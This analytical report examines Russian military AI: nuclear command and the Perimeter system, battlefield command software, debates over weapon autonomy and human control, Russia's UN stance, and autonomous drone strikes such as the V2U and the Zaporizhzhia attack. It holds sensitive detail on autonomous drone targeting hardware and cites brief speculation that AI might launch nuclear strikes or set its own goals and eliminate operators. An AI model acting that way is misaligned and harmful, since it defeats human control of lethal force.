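Russian military authors propose the same division of work for nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a CNA study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) found that these authors insist on keeping people in the loop. McDonnell and colleagues expected Russia to use AI mainly to speed up early warning, help commanders analyse information, and improve missile defences and the guidance of new weapons, but said that questions remained about the Soviet system Perimeter.

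Perimeter, nicknamed "Dead Hand", is meant to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike kills or disables Russia's leaders. The authorities switch it on in a crisis. Its sensors monitor for signs of a nuclear attack, and if the leadership can no longer act, the system can order the remaining forces to launch. CNA describes it as probably semi-automatic. A human crew is believed to compare the sensor data with the authority the leaders delegated beforehand. The system may have made a hasty launch less likely, since a leader who knows retaliation is assured can wait to see whether a warning is false.

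In 2021 CNA inferred from Perimeter's existence that Russia prefers semi-automatic to fully automatic systems. Samuel Bendett repeated the inference in his 2024 paper for CNAS, which Fox News quoted. The inference is plausible but weak, because Soviet designers made the choice with Soviet computers, and today's General Staff may have kept the system only because it already existed. The public description of the human crew is also uncertain, and the more guarded wording McDonnell and colleagues chose in 2023 seems better.

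In February 2021 TASS reported that Russia would use AI to improve how its early-warning radars measure and assess incoming threats, but that no part of the system would "think" on its own. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) surveys the wider Russian literature. It quotes a passage in which radars and command posts detected a launch, but personnel analysed the missile's flight and then decided whether it was valid. The survey also found that Russia's military authors and its foreign policy experts only occasionally overlap. Assurances from diplomats may therefore be a poor guide to what military engineers are working on.

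The clearest statement from the military side is an article by Galkin and two co-authors in *Military Thought* in January 2021. They wanted Russia to use AI to follow rapid changes in the political and military situation, but to leave the final decision on nuclear use to the people responsible for it. They also reviewed the American debate, including an article titled "America Needs a Dead Hand", and claimed that, according to most studies, an AI might launch a nuclear strike if it saw an advantage. CNA points out that they omitted a public statement by the head of the Pentagon's AI centre, who had rejected the idea of a US Dead Hand in September 2019. Their account would have given Russian readers a more alarming picture of American plans than the evidence justified.

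Analysis and decision are hard to separate when leaders have only minutes to decide. McDonnell and colleagues list misplaced trust in AI, fading human skills and shorter decision times among the ways AI could raise nuclear risk, though they also think earlier warning could give leaders more time. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, is more pessimistic. Records of past nuclear crises are secret or incomplete, so an AI trained on them would have gaps that its users could not see. It might work as designed and still misread a signal from an opponent who thinks about deterrence differently. A president who received such an analysis would formally make the decision, but would base it on the AI's account of events.

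Zatsepina does not claim that Russia has put AI into its nuclear decision-making, and the other public evidence doesn't show it either. In a paper for CNAS, Bendett calls the use of AI in nuclear command likely. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, reported that AI tools were "being explored" for nuclear command.

### What the war changed

The wartime evidence on conventional command is much better. Kateryna Bondar's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (CSIS, 2026) draws on General Staff journals, official media and more than 150 Telegram channels and groups. She found that Russia had stopped prioritizing a single all-embracing ACS and had turned to small programs for particular jobs at the front.

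The ministry had worked on the larger system since the early 2000s. It wrote standards for everything from terminology to data exchange, and in 2013 it adopted Astra Linux, a Russian operating system, for the project. Bondar blames the disappointing results more on organisation than on technology. The state institutes in charge know how to build missiles and jammers but not modern software, and they still rely heavily on paper questionnaires to learn what users need.

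In March 2021 a Russian military weekly compared Russia's unified tactical-level control system favourably with a failed American predecessor of JADC2. According to CSIS, the Russian system had reached production by 2018, but its data links were unreliable and it worked poorly under jamming. In August 2025 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced another tactical system, Svod, with field trials due that autumn. Bondar could not establish whether Svod was new or a reworking of older projects.

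Meanwhile, soldiers had adopted civilian apps on their own. They used AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, until a copy with hidden spyware began circulating in early 2025, and they streamed drone footage over Discord, a chat service for gamers that Russia banned in 2024. Domestic programs followed, including Glaz/Groza, which dates from 2023 and was fairly widespread by August 2025. Its developer is unknown.

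A drone pilot using Glaz places a crosshair on a target and marks it with one click. The program works out the coordinates and sends them to a teammate's tablet, where Groza calculates the range, direction and elevation for the guns from stored firing tables. After the first shell lands, the pilot marks the point of impact and Groza corrects the aim. CSIS says this has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. None of these steps requires AI. Conventional automation works here because correcting artillery fire is one of the repetitive tasks in war.

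AI may come next, because Russia has begun to collect the data. In mid-2025 Belousov ordered a single database of the losses that drones inflict on the enemy. A ministry video from that August showed software that gathers reports from all types of drone and ties each pilot's footage to a personal number, so that nobody can inflate their results. CSIS thinks the video was most likely part of a propaganda effort but still shows some of what the military is working on. The footage also goes into training sets for AI. This would ease the shortage of examples that Burenok's group complained about in 2018, but mainly for recognising and hitting targets, because strike videos contain little about command decisions such as when a division should retreat.

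The technology shows the same imbalance. Russian specialists rate AI for images and other sensor data at levels 6 to 9 on the usual nine-level scale of technical readiness, from working prototype to proven equipment. They rate text analysis at levels 1 to 3, or early research. The text rating describes what the Russian military has available, since civilian language models are far more advanced. Text matters a great deal in a headquarters. A study cited by CSIS found that paperwork takes up more than 55% of the time commanders spend planning and running missions.

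Foreign models are an obvious way to catch up. In the summary of its study, CSIS says that Russian developers are adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for military use, and it names Mistral, Qwen, LLaMA and the image-recognition system YOLO. The body of the study is more cautious about text. There, CSIS reports that no certified military text tools are in use and predicts that the armed forces will "likely" borrow from civilian developers. It bases this prediction partly on Russian job advertisements, which show what those developers work with. It is therefore reasonable to expect military use of foreign language models, but the study doesn't document any.

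CNA's 2021 report was largely right about what Russia wanted AI for. CNA expected AI to manage information for commanders, and Russian plans still give AI that role. The most ambitious part of those plans is forecasting losses and the pace of an advance. CNA also described a network that would connect reconnaissance directly to artillery, which is roughly what Glaz/Groza does. Jeffrey Edmonds told Defense One that the biggest improvements were at the tactical and operational levels. He was right about the tactical level, though volunteers and civilian engineers, rather than the defence industry, made much of the progress there.

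CNA accepted the ministry's claims about the umbrella system too readily. By early 2025, Russian military scholars admitted that their forces still had no full system for managing drones and were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine. CSIS also reports no move towards the automatic distribution of missile strikes that *Izvestiya* had described.

Russia may again pursue a single system after the war. In its 2025 study, CNA found that Russian strategists still hope to win a future war with rapid, overwhelming force at the outset, supported by long-range precision strikes. That would require far closer coordination between the services than the current war does. The ministry already plans to introduce Svod in all operational units.

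## Military robots and the place of human control

Russian planners want AI in headquarters to advise officers, who would still give the orders. At the front, jamming can cut a robot's radio link to its officers, so its designers have to decide in advance what it may do alone. Russian generals, scientists and lawyers have disagreed about that in print since at least 2018. In 2021 CNA found that they had not worked out where human control would end. By 2026 Russia was probably already using drones that choose their own targets.

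### What counts as a robot

Russia's military encyclopedia defines a robotic system as one that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on it, both by itself and with an operator in the control loop. The typical example is an uncrewed vehicle with "elements of artificial intelligence", navigation equipment and manipulators that do a person's work. It might destroy tanks, scout, clear mines or decontaminate ground.

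The US definitions are based on who chooses the target. Under the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which CNA compares with the Russian entry, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. It still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The US definitions would therefore put an armed robot that waits for permission to fire in a different class from one that doesn't. The Russian definition covers both as robotic systems, along with unarmed mine-clearers.

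CNA concluded that the Russian military had no clear classification of autonomous systems and no clear set of official definitions. It also saw no sign of a rigorous Russian discussion of the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous systems, though it added that the whole field struggles to define autonomy. CNA instead used a list of seven dimensions from a NATO volume, including having goals, sensing, making decisions and adapting, which it says is not a taxonomy. The list is also little help with weapons, since the Russian example for decision-making is a design for semi-autonomous dredging machines.

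In a 2022 *Military Thought* article that CNA translated, E.A. Glukhov, a colonel in the military legal service, divided robots into three types: those with a rigid program, those under an operator's control, and those with AI. He presented the Western scheme as another version of this list, although it classifies robots by what is left for a person to do rather than by how the machine is built. Under the Western scheme, a person approves each attack ("in the loop"), watches and can intervene ("on the loop"), or takes no part ("out of the loop"). A sea mine, for example, runs a rigid program and explodes without anyone's approval, so it belongs in the lowest of Glukhov's categories but in the highest Western one, "out of the loop."

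### From controlling a robot to giving it a task

Colonel General Zarudnitsky, the head of the General Staff's academy, wrote in *Military Thought* in January 2021 that he expected armies to move from the principle of "robot control" to "setting tasks for the robot".

Suppose a tracked robot with a machine gun has to destroy a mortar somewhere in a village. Under robot control, an operator uses its cameras to steer it down each street, decides whether the tube behind a shed is a mortar or a drainpipe, aims, and fires. The operator can wait if a van full of villagers pulls up beside the mortar, but the robot is useless if jamming cuts the link.

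An operator who only sets the task marks the village on a map, enters "mortars" as the target type and sets a time limit. The robot chooses the route, decides what is a mortar and when to fire, and continues if its link to the operator fails. Whether it waits for the van depends on a rule someone wrote weeks earlier and on whether its software recognises the van.

The formula does not specify whether a person must give approval before the robot fires. Vitaly Davydov, deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, had said in 2020 that a person would set the robots' task and also keep control of their actions. Zarudnitsky wrote of control giving way to the setting of tasks. Glukhov's view was closer to Zarudnitsky's. He wrote that the operator of an AI robot sets only the final goal, not the steps towards it.

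### Is full autonomy inevitable?

Zarudnitsky thought the move to greater autonomy was inevitable and that Russia had to plan for it. CNA found the same sense of inevitability across Russian discussions, along with a clear awareness of the technical difficulties and ethical risks. No single author in CNA's account makes the whole case, but it can be assembled from several.

The most popular premise is that robots spare soldiers. Andrei Grigoryev, then the foundation's director, predicted in 2016 that wars would be fought by operators and machines, with soldiers gradually leaving the battlefield. Viktor Bondarev, a former head of Russia's Aerospace Forces, added that Russia is short of people and can send robots where human units might be ambushed. These arguments support moving soldiers back, which remote control already does. In exercises in 2021, operators drove the Uran-9 and Nerekhta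 combat robots from about 1.5 kilometres away. The war has since strengthened the premise, because removing a drone's pilot would spare a soldier too. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a report for *The New York Times*, writes that drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine.

Speed is a more direct argument for autonomy. Davydov said that robots can act faster, more accurately and more selectively than people, and Glukhov warned that any delay in a decision can mean defeat. In 2018, Burenok, Durnev and Kryukov described a shortage of training data, which is a good reason not to let AI plan an ingenious offensive, but diving a drone into a parked truck doesn't require ingenuity. They also worried that future systems might set their own goals and so eliminate the operator, a problem that faster machines make worse.

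CNA thinks the sense of inevitability comes mainly from what Russians believe the United States and China intend, and Glukhov counts more than 40 countries developing robots that can fight without people. Burenok warned in 2021 against calling simple automation AI, and a count of rival AI weapons will be too high if it includes every machine with a fixed program. Even an accurate count would show only that many governments want such weapons. Governments have agreed to ban other weapons they once wanted, including the blinding lasers that Glukhov lists in the same article.

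Military writers, including Galkin and two co-authors in January 2021, noted that narrow AI programs have no common environment in which to work together. Their most speculative premise is that, if a country built one, the programs could form their own "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and make their own decisions. CNA says this line of thought usually ends in speculation that machines will fully replace people at the tactical level and just above it. Building such an environment would be difficult, given how poorly Russia's attempts at a single command network have gone. Galkin and his co-authors still wanted people to decide on nuclear use.

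Two senior officials rejected the conclusion. Yuri Borisov, then a deputy defence minister, argued in 2018 that new technologies will not work without people because people create them. This doesn't follow, since people can build machines that run on their own. Vladimir Putin said in December 2020 that AI would never replace humans, who must ultimately control it, and that AI systems should be seen as "faithful assistants".

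Putin's statement makes more sense as an instruction than as a prediction, and a president can forbid a weapon that his generals think inevitable. But he didn't say which decisions must be left to humans, and Glukhov also quotes him calling for robots with "a high degree of autonomy". CNA noticed the same gap in official statements generally. Some officials forecast complete autonomy and others promise permanent human control, but their statements offered no way to balance the two.

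Samuel Bendett wrote in his 2024 paper for CNAS that Russian military thinkers expect people to stay firmly in the loop in the near term, but expect technology to absorb and then replace human involvement in military operations in the long term.

This describes the literature convincingly and explains how one officer can hold both opinions, though Putin's "never" doesn't fit the sequence at all. The formula also mostly postpones the problem, because it gives no date for the change and no test that a machine would have to pass first. Glukhov cites Russian press reports that the military will turn to fully autonomous drones and groups of systems by 2035 at the latest, but that engineering deadline doesn't set a safety standard. The change could also reach small drones decades before it reaches a division's artillery, without anyone announcing that the near term was over.

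### The official position

The MOD's concept for weapons with AI dates from 26 July 2022. Its title, in CNAS's translation, covers both how the forces develop such weapons and how they use them. An older military robotics programme, launched in 2014 and running to 2025, is classified, but the 2022 concept became public at the United Nations in March 2023. Russia probably chose the UN deliberately, because it has long argued there that states can regulate these weapons through their own rules and existing law.

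The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that restricts arms such as incendiaries and some mines. CNA's 2021 report says that Russia attended every meeting on lethal autonomous weapons from 2014 until September 2020, when it stayed away after trying to have the session postponed. It opposed any binding new limits and gave three reasons:

- **Definitions.** States must first agree on what such a weapon is, or a ban could also hold back useful civilian technology.
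- **Existing law.** International humanitarian law already applies in full and needs no update.
- **Timing.** The weapons do not exist. A Russian paper of 2017 called them "as yet non-existent".

The demand for definitions would be more convincing if the Russian military had clear ones of its own. The argument about timing is hard to reconcile with what Russian officers were publishing at home. Zarudnitsky was telling officers to prepare for autonomy, and by 2022 Glukhov was stating as fact in the General Staff's own journal that autonomous weapons had already attacked people, citing Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya in 2020. Other analysts dispute that case.

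Russia offered "meaningful human control" as a possible point of agreement, but CNA doubted that states could agree on what makes control meaningful without politicising the question. CNA noted that the United States also opposed a binding treaty, but judged that only Russia was unwilling to cooperate even on definitions and a framework. CNA expected Russia to keep resisting, and so far it has. Russia voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons in December 2023 and December 2024. Only Belarus and North Korea joined it in the second vote.

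Glukhov, whose article was published within weeks of the ministry's concept, is much less satisfied with existing law. He writes that neither international law nor Russian legislation requires a person to take part when a robot carries out a lethal action. Russia's AI strategy deals mainly with civil matters such as ownership and compensation. He thinks the government's technical specifications can't fill the gap because they only describe the desired product, while law binds everyone and the state enforces it.

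He is most worried about responsibility. Under Article 54 of the Russian constitution, nobody can be held responsible for an act that was not an offence when they committed it, so nobody can be held responsible for misusing AI weapons until there are rules for them. A machine that rewrites its own program makes it even harder to assign responsibility, because then the developer, as well as the operator, doesn't know what it will do.

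Glukhov wants the law to name the weapons that only a person may fire, and to state when a machine may act without approval, such as when a missile or drone approaches a command post. He does not ask for a ban. He leaves open whether a machine may attack without approval, saying only that this needs clarification. The law should also make a machine stop when someone raises a white flag or lies wounded. A person who approves the machine's proposals, he says, must not become a "Pavlov's dog" who presses whatever button the AI recommends, and should be free to disagree without legal penalty. This last proposal is the most practical in the article, because an officer who faces punishment for overruling the computer has only nominal control.

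### The V2U

In April 2026 Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. The V2U is small and crudely built, and carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms over 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukrainian specialists who took apart V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 found modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have contacted them at least some of the time. Those intercepted that October and November had no modem or other outside link. They navigated with cameras, a laser altimeter and stored terrain profiles, and found targets with YOLOv5, an image-recognition network running on an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer.

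The later drones had no modem, so nobody could steer them after launch. A missile flying to stored coordinates doesn't need a modem either, so its absence doesn't show that the drones chose their own targets. The recognition software is the evidence for that, and the two findings together justify the word "likely".

Bondar's example of the danger is weaker evidence. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But this happened before the drones with modems were intercepted, so an operator may have been involved. Bondar also reports, as an inference, that the drones may recognise one another by markings painted on their wings.

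Galkin and his co-authors expected machines to take over decisions once a network connected them. If the V2U works as Bondar thinks, it became autonomous for a different reason. Russian engineers removed the connection because Ukraine could jam it, so the machine had to make decisions without an operator.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The Molniya is a cheap aircraft made of foam and plywood, and Russia launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025 alone. The standard model is a semi-autonomous weapon in US terms, because an operator locks on to the target and simple machine vision holds the drone on course if the signal fails.

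Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators told Kramer that this drone was different. People had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station, but near the station it picked its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. It hit a wall on the way in. Local air defence officials said Russia had been testing such drones on fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. The headline of Ruberry's (2026) report, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, omits that people chose the gas station.

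The evidence is uneven. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian exile news outlet, the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found no antennas for an operator's signal. That makes remote control very unlikely. *Times* reporters photographed Jetson Orin modules in the debris of two other drones. Nvidia confirmed the identification and said that it does not sell the product in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

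Bondar told Kramer that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The drone's code is arguably better proof, because the module could also be used to navigate or to track a target that a person had chosen. Ukrainian officials say the module was unencrypted and the code showed which objects the drone had been trained to attack. But only they have described the code, and Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Bondar also said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Her April study had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but "casualties" can include the wounded.

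If the Ukrainian account is right, the strike closely followed Zarudnitsky's formula, since an operator set the task and the drone carried it out on its own. It is less clear how the Pentagon's definitions would classify the drone. It selected a tank without further human action, which makes it autonomous. But a lawyer could argue that the tanks at one named gas station are a "specific target group" that a person had selected, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described it to Kramer as a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track certain objects.

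Anna Nadibaidze, who studies military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, argued in Meduza's November podcast *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026) that talk of "killer robots" misses what matters about the strike. The known facts support at least part of her argument. Nobody has suggested that the software was searching for people to attack, and a person sent the explosive drone to a gas station in a city. The same order could have killed the same three people if a pilot had been at the controls, although a pilot might also have seen them and turned away.

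Nadibaidze also judged that Russia still trails Ukraine in military AI but is no less of a threat. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the *Times* that the country has been testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea. By late August nobody had reported deaths from those tests.
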